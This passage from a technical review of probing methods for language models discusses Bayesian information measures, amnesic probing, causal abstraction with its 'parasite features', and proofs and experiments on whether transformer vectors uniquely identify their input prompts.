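They developed this measure to study how much a language model learns when it is trained further on a new task. If every example has an independent random label, the expected value is zero, because memorising the training labels doesn't help on the test set. Control tasks would still give a positive value, because each word keeps its random label in the test text. Donoway and colleagues stress that the result depends on the training algorithm. For example, a high learning rate may lead to a better final model but worse predictions during training. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge the same dependence in their measures.

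### Information for an agent with limited data

Pimentel and Cotterell take limited data into account by measuring information for a Bayesian agent, which starts with a prior over the weights of its probe and updates it on a labelled dataset $d_N$ of $N$ examples. The Bayesian mutual information is

$$I_\theta(R\to T\mid d_N)=H_\theta(T\mid d_N)-H_\theta(T\mid R,d_N).$$

Both terms are cross-entropies. The first uses the agent's predictions without the vector, and the second uses its predictions with it.

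Labelled data can therefore add information by bringing the agent's probabilities closer to the true ones. Processing the input can also help, as Pimentel and Cotterell prove with a label that depends on how far a number lies above or below its mean. An agent that doesn't know the mean predicts the label better if the mean is subtracted first, even though the subtraction is reversible and leaves the Shannon information unchanged. BERT could help a probe in the same way, by computing something the probe would otherwise have to learn from examples.

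Evidence can also mislead. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins separately, and the agent wrongly expects them to match. Before seeing either coin, it gives heads and tails equal probability, so the first coin costs 1 bit. After seeing the second coin, it gives a match a probability of 2/3. Matches actually happen half the time, so the average cost of the first coin is now

$$\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac32+\tfrac12\log_2 3\approx 1.085\text{ bits.}$$

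The Bayesian mutual information is 1 − 1.085 = −0.085 bits, while the Shannon information is zero because the coins are independent. The agent would seem to have gained about 0.082 bits if the average were taken over its own beliefs. Pimentel and Cotterell average over the true frequencies so that such false confidence counts as a loss.

### Learning curves in four languages

Pimentel and Cotterell measured how this information grows with the number of labelled examples, from one to a whole corpus, in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. For each of 50 dataset sizes, they randomly picked a probe with up to two hidden layers and trained it on each representation. They then plotted the best results.

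In English, part-of-speech information was easiest to extract from ALBERT. In the other languages, multilingual BERT was about as informative as fastText. Random vectors for each word type started far behind fastText but nearly caught up once there was enough data, most clearly in English. The theory predicts this because both kinds of vector identify the word, so they have the same Shannon information about its tag and differ only in how quickly a probe learns from them.

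On dependency labels, most of the curves were still rising at the largest amount of data available. With very little data, the BERT-type models had negative values, so the agent would have done better to ignore the vectors and guess from the label frequencies. FastText already had positive values with that little data. Pimentel and Cotterell explain that high-dimensional vectors combined with a weak prior let the agent overfit the few examples it has. Their approximation of the agent may also have contributed. A true Bayesian agent averages its predictions over all plausible weights, but theirs used only the most probable ones, which tends to make predictions overconfident.

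### What happens with unlimited data

| Measure | As the number of examples grows |
|---|---|
| Online codelength | grows without limit |
| Surplus over the true conditional entropy | usually grows without limit, but ever more slowly |
| Surplus over a higher tolerance that the probe can reach | stays finite |
| Bayesian mutual information | approaches mutual information or V-information |

Every additional label adds to the codelength as long as the vectors leave any uncertainty about the tag. Whitney and colleagues present surplus description length as bounded. Pimentel and Cotterell argue that it goes to infinity, because they interpret it as the information that the data give the agent about its own weights, and specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits.

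Who is right depends on the tolerance. An agent that learns a coin's bias by tossing it soon predicts almost as well as someone who knows the bias, but never quite as well. Its surplus therefore grows roughly as $\tfrac12\log_2 N$, reaching about 5 bits after a thousand tosses and 10 after a million. Pimentel and Cotterell are therefore right if the tolerance equals the true entropy. In practice, Whitney and colleagues set the tolerance slightly higher, so the agent eventually reaches it and the surplus stops growing.

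Bayesian mutual information converges to the Shannon value if the agent's probe family contains the true probabilities, and to V-information if it doesn't. In the first case, the end of the curve measures only the language, as in the earlier theorem about perfect probes, so any evidence about the model is in how fast the curve rises. The sum of the curve's values over the first $N$ examples is the number of bits by which the vectors shorten Alice's code, on average, if she and Bob update their beliefs after every label.

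### Probing as measuring inductive bias

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, argue that researchers should stop asking how much linguistic structure a representation contains and ask how much it helps a learner. They treat the representation and the probe as a single model and measure its inductive bias, meaning how well its assumptions suit the task before it sees any labels. Their measure is the Bayesian evidence, the probability that the model gives to all the correct labels when the probe's weights come from the prior:

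$$p(t_{1:n}\mid r_{1:n},P)=\int p(\theta\mid P)\prod_{i=1}^{n}q_\theta(t_i\mid r_i)\,d\theta.$$

Here $P$ specifies the probe's architecture and prior. The evidence is low if the probe is too simple to produce the labels or so flexible that it could have produced almost any labels. The negative logarithm of the evidence is a codelength, and Voita and Titov's variational code is an upper bound on it. The main difference between the two methods is that Immer and colleagues choose the best probe for each representation separately.

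The earlier encoders A and B illustrate this. In order from 1 to 4, the numbers have the tags noun, verb, noun, verb on A and noun, noun, verb, verb on B. A probe with one threshold can label four numbers in eight ways. If its prior gives each labelling the same probability, the correct labelling of B has a probability of 1/8, or a codelength of 3 bits. No threshold labels A correctly. A fully flexible probe can produce all 16 labellings and needs 4 bits on either encoder. B therefore has the shorter codelength, at 3 bits with the threshold probe, compared with 4 bits for A with the flexible probe.

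Immer and colleagues applied the method to 28 tasks. The word and dependency tasks covered six languages, and the sentence tasks were in English. For dependency labels, BERT had a better inductive bias than fastText in every language. FastText was better for tense and for every word-level task in Turkish. They attribute the Turkish result to the language's long words made of many parts, which suit fastText because it builds each vector from pieces of the word. Probes with hidden layers usually had the highest evidence on word and dependency tasks. Even linear probes could overfit, and many of their weights were best set to zero.

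The method never ranked random representations above pretrained ones, and Immer and colleagues present this as solving a problem seen in earlier work. But their random baseline gave each word token a vector unrelated to the text. Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks processed real sentences, so the resulting vectors contained information about grammar. Voita and Titov's random version of ELMo is a fairer comparison, and it shortened the code considerably on several tasks.

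### The prior and the size of the dataset

A researcher who replaces a fixed probe with a prior still has to choose the prior. If Immer and colleagues' method could also select a probe that only checks whether a number is odd or even, that probe would allow only two labellings, so the codelength for A would fall to 1 bit and A would beat B. A prior that favours small weights is a similar choice about which patterns count as simple.

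Choosing the prior's strength separately for each representation avoids one problem with *Pareto Probing*'s nuclear norm, because adjusting the prior can cancel the effect of the vectors' length. But this adjustment uses the labels, and Bob would need to know which prior Alice had chosen. Specifying a choice among a few architectures adds a negligible number of bits, but the extra bits may matter when every weight has its own prior strength, as in one of Immer and colleagues' experiments.

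Dataset size also remains a choice, because model evidence, like codelength, is calculated for a particular set of labels. Someone building a tagger can use the number of labels they have available, but a question about BERT itself doesn't determine a dataset size. A learning curve is therefore more informative than a score at any single size.

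## The case for asking what the model itself uses

Selectivity, V-information and description length concern what a probe can extract from a representation. But, as Belinkov warns, the model may never use what the probe finds. Some researchers conclude that extractable information matters only if the model uses it. They test whether it does by changing the representation and checking whether the output changes.

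### Properties that are useless for the task

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that can't help them with their task. The networks judged whether the first sentence of a pair entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. From MultiNLI, a collection of about 393,000 such pairs, they selected the roughly 70,000 in which the main verb of each sentence is in the past tense. Tense can't help a network judge these pairs, because it never varies. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on an equally large sample of the whole collection, where tense varies. They repeated the experiment with pairs whose subjects are all singular, and again with pairs whose objects are all singular.

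The table gives probe accuracies for networks that average the vectors of a bidirectional LSTM. Guessing would be right half the time. Some networks started from GloVe, a set of word vectors already trained on other text, and others started from random word vectors.

| Property | GloVe, property varies | GloVe, property constant | Random, property varies | Random, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
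| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Probes did about equally well whether or not the property could have helped the network learn its task. They couldn't have succeeded by memorising word types, because the words that reveal the property in the probes' training sentences don't appear in the test sentences. Much of the information came from the GloVe embeddings, and a researcher who probed only the finished network might have concluded that the network learned it from the task.

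Ravichander and colleagues labelled tense automatically, and their labels matched those of the probing data for only 89 per cent of sentences, so their selection probably included some present-tense pairs. An artificial task avoids this problem. The networks read two strings of the letters "a" and "b" and judged whether both began with the same letter. In half of the strings, the researchers inserted a "c" at a random position after the first letter, where it didn't affect the answer. Probes still detected the "c" well above chance. They did worse on networks with smaller vectors, although those networks solved the task just as well, so networks may retain irrelevant information when their vectors have spare capacity.

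Large models retain a lot of information about their input. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave three vision-language models images and asked questions such as "is there a blue sphere?", to be answered in one word. Linear probes on the best layer recovered almost every attribute of the scene nearly perfectly, including the colours and number of objects that the question didn't mention. The main exception was the object's position in the image.

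The researchers then probed the logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next word pieces before the softmax. The scores for "yes" and "no" mainly reflected things that could change the answer, such as noise they had added to the image. Probes that used more of the highest scores could also detect the material and size of the sphere and, to some extent, the properties of other objects.

The sphere's material therefore affected the model's output even though the answer didn't require it. Whether a property is "unused" depends on which outputs are considered. A property may be irrelevant to a yes-or-no answer but still shift the scores of other words, or become useful when the user asks a follow-up question. Some of this leakage is unavoidable because the scores are a linear function of the last layer's final, rescaled vector, so a large enough set of them usually determines that vector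 completely.

### Amnesic probing

To test for use directly, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, delete a property from the representation and measure how much worse the model becomes at its own task. They start with an ordinary linear probe. If the property has two values, the probe's weights define one direction $w$, and projection removes the part of the vector $h$ that lies along it:

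$$\tilde h = h-\frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

The probe can no longer predict the property from $\tilde h$, since $w^\top\tilde h=0$. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains one, removes its direction too, and repeats until a linear probe does hardly better than always choosing the most common label. For a property with many values, each round removes one direction per value.

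Any damage to the vectors might worsen the model's performance, so a control removes the same number of random directions. If this worsens performance as much as removing the directions that encode the property, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the property.

Elazar and colleagues applied the method to the last layer of the smaller BERT, whose vectors have 768 dimensions, and used BERT to predict words from the altered vectors. The input included the words to be predicted, so the task was close to copying, and BERT got 94 per cent right from the unaltered vectors.

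| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction, random removal | Word prediction, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
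| Phrase starts | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Phrase ends | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes can find where phrases start and end, but removing this information made BERT's predictions slightly better. Removing part-of-speech tags did far more harm than removing random directions, mostly to predictions of function words. When the word to be predicted was hidden, removing coarse tags lowered BERT's score by 74 points on conjunctions and 9 on nouns, and BERT replaced words such as "and" and "of" with "rotate" and "say".

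Elazar and colleagues report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance to BERT. This is weak evidence, because it rests on only six properties whose accuracies aren't comparable. A probe that scores 93.5 per cent on named entities is only 7 points better than a constant guess, while one that scores 76 per cent on dependency labels is 65 points better. If we rank the properties by this improvement, the correlation with the loss in word prediction when each is removed is 0.77. Phrase boundaries are better evidence, because probes beat the constant guess on them by about 25 points even though removing that information didn't harm word prediction.

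Even there, the conclusion holds only for the last layer. In the version with hidden words, removing phrase boundaries from some middle layers slightly reduced accuracy. BERT may use the boundaries in those layers and no longer need them by the last one.

The evidence on dependency labels is also weaker than Elazar and colleagues suggest. When the word was hidden, removing information about the labels cut BERT's accuracy from 57.0 to 4.7 per cent, but removing random directions had the same effect. By the study's own criterion, this result doesn't show that BERT uses the labels in that setting. INLP had removed 820 directions, more than the number of dimensions in the vectors, so probably little information of any kind was left.

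### Removing too much or too little

A drop in performance shows that the model used a property only if the procedure removed that property and nothing else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that the procedure can fail to do this even in favourable conditions. Suppose a vector's first coordinate records a person's gender and its second records their profession, and a model predicts the profession from the sign of the second coordinate alone. Removing only gender requires the probe to find the direction $(1,0)$, but if gender and profession are correlated in the data, it may find a slanted direction such as $(2,1)$.

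Now take two people with the same profession and different genders:

| Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (0.2, −0.4) |
| (−3, 1) | (−1, 2) |

The first person's second coordinate has changed sign, so the model gets their profession wrong. A researcher who saw accuracy fall would wrongly conclude that the model had been using gender.

More data of the same kind may not help. Kumar and colleagues assume a probe trained to find the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes. A correlated feature can widen this gap even when gender alone separates the classes perfectly, so the probe gives that feature some weight. Repeating the projection can make things worse and may eventually erase the whole vector.

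Part of the remedy is to remove fewer directions. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran three of the BERT experiments with two newer methods. For each label, mean projection removes one direction, which runs from the average vector of all other words to the average vector of the words with that label. LEACE also needs few directions and has been proven to remove all linear information about the property. For dependency labels, the two methods removed 41 directions, while INLP removed 779. Each cell in the table gives two accuracies for BERT, the first with the property removed and the second with the same number of random directions removed instead.

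| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With INLP, random removal now did more damage than removing dependency labels or fine tags, so two of the three results fail the control. With the newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, all three results pass. The original finding still holds in direction, but the size of the effect depends on the method. Removing dependency labels causes a drop of 85 points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, so we can't give a single figure for how much BERT uses them.

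The control has also become easier to pass. Removing 41 random directions out of 768 hardly affects BERT, so removing almost any 41 directions that matter for some reason would do more damage. The control matches the number of directions removed but not how much other information they carry.

Another check is to give the correct labels back to the model, retrain its last step and see whether performance recovers. Performance rose to about 97 per cent in every case after LEACE or mean projection, compared with 87 per cent after INLP had removed dependency labels. This suggests that the newer methods destroyed little information that the labels couldn't replace. However, the extra training also helps, as Elazar and colleagues found that adding labels and retraining improved even undamaged vectors by 3 to 4 points.

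All three methods can also remove too little, because they target only what a linear probe can read. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse tags from any one of BERT's first seven layers, with all words visible, probes on later layers recovered them with a loss of only 6 to 13 points. Enough information survived for later layers to rebuild the tags, perhaps from traces of the words' identities. Barez and colleagues add that a model may hold the same information in several places or reach the same answer in another way. A model may therefore have used a property even if its performance is unchanged after the removal.

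### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can also swap information between two inputs instead of deleting it. Causal abstraction uses such swaps to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Sutter and colleagues illustrate this with the text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task uses one inner variable to record whether the giver was introduced first or second, then outputs the other person's name.

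The variable's value is "second" in this sentence, which is the base input. In another sentence, the source, the first person is the giver. Copying the variable's value from the source into the algorithm's run on the base changes the output to "Kristi". If the network works in the same way, copying the corresponding part of its internal state from the source run into the base run should make it output "Kristi" too.

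The difficulty is to find the corresponding part, which needn't be a particular set of neurons. An alignment map $\phi$ therefore turns a layer's vectors $h$ into new coordinates $z=\phi(h)$, a few of which stand for the variable. The researcher replaces those $k$ coordinates of the base with the source's and maps the result back:

$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(z^{\text{source}}_1,\dots,z^{\text{source}}_k,\;z^{\text{base}}_{k+1},\dots,z^{\text{base}}_d\big).$$

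The network continues from $h'$. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The map $\phi$ only has to be invertible, so researchers must also decide which maps to allow. They usually train $\phi$ to make the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible.

### Why unrestricted maps always succeed

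Sutter and colleagues' theorem, that an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm for the same task, rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer is injective, so its vectors identify the input.
- Every output is reachable from every layer, meaning that some vector at that layer leads to it.
- The network has a separate neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in a suitable order, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
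- The network solves the task.

Injectivity plays much the same role here as in Pimentel and colleagues' argument about mutual information. Since the vectors identify the input, a complicated enough map can compute the value of any variable in any algorithm, place it in one coordinate, and keep the rest of the information in the others. A swap then produces a combination of coordinates that may match no real input. Nothing in the network determines where $\phi^{-1}$ should send such a combination, so a suitable map can do the algorithm's computation itself by sending the combination to a vector that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires.

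An intervention therefore has the same weakness as a perfect probe, because an unrestricted map can make any property of the sentence appear to control the output. The proof of this does not apply if the maps must be linear, but that restriction assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, which is often what the researcher wanted to find out. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

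### Perfect matches with networks that can't do the task

The theorem shows only that a map exists. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to train such maps, including on networks that the theorem doesn't cover because they can't do the task. They used the algorithm for Juana and Kristi with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their non-linear maps were small invertible neural networks.

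With these maps, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent on Pythia models of every size with random weights. The maps also fitted the fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task, though less well than the random ones. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the vectors of small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which would make the information harder for the maps to extract.

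How closely a model appears to match the algorithm during training depends heavily on the map. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers matched it perfectly only later, and linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained. Linear maps thus followed the model's own ability most closely. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive to conclude from this that the variable is linearly encoded, but say that they can't justify the conclusion formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did without any intervention, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

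A smaller experiment had a similar outcome. The task was to judge whether two vectors are equal exactly when two others are. With non-linear maps, the match to an algorithm that computes both equalities was nearly perfect in every layer of the network. With linear maps, the match became much worse in the third layer, so linear maps alone would have seemed to show where the network stores the equalities. For another algorithm, which stores the first vector unchanged, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think that their maps were too small for it. Training may not find a map even when one exists in theory.

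They stress that the proof relies on a map built with complete knowledge of the network and its inputs, which amounts to an extreme form of overfitting. The proof doesn't imply that anyone could learn such a map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Their trained maps did work on new sentences, but accuracy was low when the test sentences contained only names absent from training. A map that had captured how the model identifies the giver shouldn't depend on which names appeared in training.

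### Generalisation as a test

Philosophers have faced a version of this problem for decades. If any mapping from physical states to computational states is acceptable, then almost any object carries out almost any computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects that debate with research on neural networks and shows how easily one algorithm turns into another. One example is a circuit that reads four bits and computes whether the first two are equal exactly when the last two are. It first computes two inner values. The value $d_1$ is 1 if the first two bits are equal, and $d_2$ is already the final answer, which the circuit then copies to the output.

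We can also describe the same circuit with a different second variable, which is 1 when $d_1$ and $d_2$ are equal and 0 otherwise. This variable is 1 exactly when the last two bits are equal. For example, with the bits 1, 1, 0, 1, $d_1$ is 1 and $d_2$ is 0, so the new variable is 0, and the last two bits differ. Under this description, the circuit works out both equalities and then compares them. The translation between the two descriptions is reversible, and interventions on one have matching interventions on the other.

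Geiger and colleagues argue that generalisation and prediction are the best ways to explore which mappings to accept. By that standard, the map that failed on new names explains little about Pythia, however well it fitted the names used to train it. This gives researchers a reason to reject some non-linear maps without rejecting all of them.

The latest work makes the problem harder by extending it to linear maps. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender, −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine, and connect its output to nothing. The model behaves exactly as before, and gender has no effect on the verb.

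Suppose that another direction in the same layer controls the verb's number, with negative values giving "is" and positive values "are", and that its value is −0.5 for both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter". An alignment map can use a direction halfway between the gender neuron and the number direction. Swapping the coordinate along it from "woman" into "man" changes the vector as follows:

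$$(\text{gender},\text{number}):\quad (-1,\,-0.5)\;\to\;(0,\,0.5).$$

The gender difference has changed the value along the number direction, and the model now predicts "are". The subject's gender appears to control the verb, but only because the map has joined two unrelated directions. The 2026 paper calls the result a parasite feature. In real models, any direction that separates the inputs without affecting the behaviour in question can play the gender neuron's role. Ravichander and colleagues' experiments suggest that there will be many such directions, since networks keep information that their task doesn't need.

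Sutter and colleagues report finding parasite features in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. They used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations and a standard method for training alignment maps. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of the model.

Testing on new inputs may not expose a parasite feature. The non-linear map failed on new names because it had memorised the old ones, but a parasite feature doesn't depend on memorisation. If, in general, one direction separates masculine from feminine subjects and the other changes the verb, their combination should work just as well on new sentences.

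## Are transformer encoders invertible in practice?

The theorem that BERT's vectors hold exactly the information in the sentence depends on the assumption that different inputs never share a vector. Pimentel and colleagues argue that there are only countably many sentences, which makes this plausible. But a network computes all its vectors with the same weights, and its structure or training could give two different inputs the same vector.

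A transformer's structure can give a word the same vector in different sentences. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves that if nothing marks each word's position, reordering the words only reorders the output vectors. A transformer without position vectors, whose attention covers both sides of each word, therefore gives "love" the same vector in "dogs love cats" and "cats love dogs", even if its weights are random. The complete set of vectors, kept in order, still distinguishes the two sentences. BERT has position vectors and avoids this particular collision, but the example shows that counting sentences is not enough for a proof.

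A second worry is that training could make a model represent different contexts identically, since predicting the next word doesn't obviously require it to distinguish two contexts with the same continuation. Some of the model's components do map different vectors to the same output. Layer normalisation, the rescaling step in each layer, gives the same output if we add a constant to every number in its input vector.

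### A proof for left-to-right transformers

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that such collisions almost surely don't happen in transformers that read from left to right. Take two different prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last layer's vector at the last position when the network has weights $\theta$. The squared distance between the two prompts' vectors is a function of the weights:

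$$h(\theta)=\lVert r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\rVert^2.$$

The prompts collide when $h(\theta)=0$.

The proof relies on $h$ being real-analytic, meaning that near every point a power series gives its exact value. Matrix products, the softmax, smooth activation functions such as GELU, and combinations of these all have this property. If an analytic function is zero throughout any region, however small, it is zero everywhere. So either $h$ is zero for all weights, or its zeros form a set of measure zero, which is a set with no volume, like a curve on a plane. Weights drawn from a continuous distribution have zero probability of falling in such a set.

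To rule out the first possibility, it is enough to find one choice of weights that separates the prompts. If the prompts end in different tokens (here, word pieces) or differ in length, we can make every layer pass its input on unchanged and give the two final tokens, or the two final positions, different starting vectors. If the prompts differ only earlier on, we can set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first place where they differ and copies information from there. (For "love" in the transformer without position vectors, no weights separate the two sentences, so the proof fails there, as it should.)

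This argument covers one pair of prompts. It extends to all pairs because a finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many of them, and a finite union of sets of measure zero also has measure zero.

Training might still steer the weights into a collision. One step of gradient descent changes $\theta$ to

$$\phi(\theta)=\theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ the step size. To make a collision likely, such steps would have to squash a region of possible weights that has volume into a set that has none. A smooth map can do this only where its Jacobian determinant, the factor by which it stretches volume locally, is zero. The determinant is also an analytic function of the weights, so again it is enough to find one point where it isn't zero. Nikolaou and colleagues choose the point where all weights are zero. From the eigenvalues they calculate there,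 the determinant is

$$(1-\eta^2\lVert w\rVert^2)^d,$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector and $w$ is the difference between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the distribution that the model should predict. The length of $w$ is always less than 1, so the determinant is positive for every step size below 1. Collisions therefore still have probability zero after any finite number of steps, whichever training examples each step uses.

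### What the proof leaves out

The theorem concerns the vector at the last position. If we apply it to the text up to each word, it implies that each word's vector identifies everything up to and including that word. Nikolaou and colleagues write that if probes fail, "it is not because the information is missing". For a probe that reads a single vector, this is true only of the words up to and including that vector's position.

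The theorem also assumes that weights and vectors have unlimited precision. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to every layer and to other smooth optimisers, such as Adam, but keeps this assumption and excludes common practices such as gradient clipping and low-precision training. On a real computer, weights can take only finitely many values, and a finite set has measure zero. Strictly speaking, a theorem about all weights outside a set of measure zero therefore guarantees nothing about any trained model. The theorem also gives no minimum distance between vectors, so two that first differ in the hundredth decimal place count as different.

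The smoothness assumption is less of a problem. All 18 recent models that Nikolaou and colleagues checked use analytic activation functions, and BERT uses GELU, which is analytic.

For bidirectional encoders such as BERT, there seems to be no published proof of invertibility that covers a trained model. Sutter and colleagues prove a result about the complete set of vectors in transformers with random weights. As Nikolaou and colleagues describe it, two prompts that differ at some position have different vectors at that position. That would be enough for the equal-information theorem, which needs only the complete set to identify the sentence, but the result does not cover trained weights.

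Much of the newer proof should carry over to BERT. The weights that separate two prompts still work when attention covers both sides, and Nikolaou and colleagues note that hiding the later words makes no difference to the argument. They treat only the last position, where BERT has an end-of-input marker, while a probe for "love" uses the vector at the position of "love". This gap looks easy to close, because an attention head can collect information at any position. The argument about training would need a new calculation, because the existing one is for predicting the next word from the last vector, while BERT is trained to fill in hidden words. Injectivity is therefore plausible for a trained BERT, but not proved.

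### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, Python code and The Pile, a mixed collection, and compared the last-position vectors of all pairs, about 5 billion per layer. With a collision threshold of 0.000001, they found none in any model. The table gives the smallest distance between any two prompts' vectors in four of the models.

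| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories 33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The closest pairs of prompts inspected were nearly identical pieces of code, typically differing only in the number of line breaks at the end. The distances grow with depth, but Von Strauss found that the vectors also get longer, and that the smallest distances stay roughly constant relative to that length. The growth therefore doesn't mean that later layers separate prompts better.

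A sample of this size can detect only fairly common collisions. If the vectors could take a billion equally likely values, 5 billion pairs would contain about five collisions on average. Finding none therefore suggests that the vectors carry at least 30 bits or so of information about the prompt, which is far less than a paragraph contains.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran two further tests where collisions seemed more likely. First, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and compared the results. For Gemma 3 1B, this gave more than 34 billion pairs per prompt, or about 343 billion in all, and again no collisions. The second test checked whether training merges contexts with the same continuation. They put 10,000 different passages from Wikipedia before the words "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", so the next word was always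 "dog". The smallest distance in the last layer was still 6.2 for Llama and 3.5 for Mistral.

All of these models process text from left to right, as do the Llama and Qwen models in which von Strauss also found no collisions at ordinary precision. The tests therefore support the assumption for BERT only by analogy.

### Recovering the prompt

If every prompt has its own vectors, it should be possible to work backwards from the vectors to the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the vectors from one layer at every position. The first vector depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens from the vocabulary until one produces that vector. It then keeps that token and finds the second one in the same way, continuing to the end of the prompt.

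In a test on GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long. Ninety were meaningful sentences and 10 were random sequences. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average when it used gradients to choose candidates, and about 65 minutes when it tried them in random order. It also recovered 150 prompts of 100 tokens each.

Having the vectors for all positions makes the problem much easier. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a 20-token prompt requires at most about a million trials. With only the final vector, the algorithm would have to search among roughly $10^{94}$ possible prompts. The theorem implies that only one of these prompts produces that vector, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding it efficiently to future work. SIPIT wouldn't work on BERT, because BERT's first vector depends on all the other tokens.

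A trained network can recover some kinds of text from a model's last layer better than others. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) cites earlier work that accurately reconstructed conversational prompts, but finds that recovery is much poorer for longer and more varied text. Badger froze small transformers and trained a second network to reconstruct 512-token inputs from the final vector alone. The second network got 5.0 per cent of the tokens right when the frozen model had been trained to predict the next word, and 4.7 per cent when the frozen model had random weights. It got 33.5 per cent right when the frozen model was an autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce its own input.

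Badger concludes that language models' final vectors contain little information about the input. This conflicts with the injectivity theorem only if "information" means the same thing in both. Badger agrees that language models almost certainly give every input in a finite dataset a different vector, but counts a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse with limited computation, roughly a day on one fast processor. The experiment therefore measures usable information. A network trained to reconstruct the input from these vectors recovered very little of it, even though the vectors almost certainly identify the input.

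### Margins and rounding

In practice, two vectors must also be far enough apart to survive rounding and noise. The relevant quantity is the margin $m$, the smallest distance between the vectors of any two prompts in a set. If noise moves each vector by at most $e$, the distance between two of them shrinks by at most $2e$. No collision can therefore occur while

$$e<\frac{m}{2}.$$

Noise above this limit could push the two closest vectors to the same point, halfway between them. Similarly, SIPIT is guaranteed to find the right token if the noise is less than half the smallest distance between the vectors that different candidate tokens would produce.

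Rounding a model's weights and rounding its vectors have different effects. When Nikolaou and colleagues stored the weights of Llama, Mistral and Phi-4-mini with 4 bits each, they found no collisions, and the smallest distance in the last layer was 54 to 109 per cent larger than at full precision. Coarser weights define a slightly different network that can still produce finely graded vectors. SIPIT also recovered all 50 test prompts of ten tokens from Mistral and Llama with 4-bit weights, after trying about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary for each token.

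Von Strauss instead ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 16-bit numbers and rounded the resulting vectors. Rounding to 8 bits per number produced no collisions, but rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers.

A shortage of possible vectors can't explain these collisions. Llama's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so even at 4 bits each there are 16,384 bits available, and 17 bits are enough to give 100,000 prompts different labels. The cause is the spacing of the levels. Von Strauss used one scale for each layer, set by the largest absolute value $R$ found anywhere in it. With $b$ bits, the step between neighbouring levels is

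$$\delta=\frac{2R}{2^b-1}.$$

At 4 bits, every number smaller than a fifteenth of $R$ becomes zero, so a few very large numbers can erase most of the differences between prompts. Von Strauss acknowledges that a separate scale for each coordinate might avoid some of the collisions.

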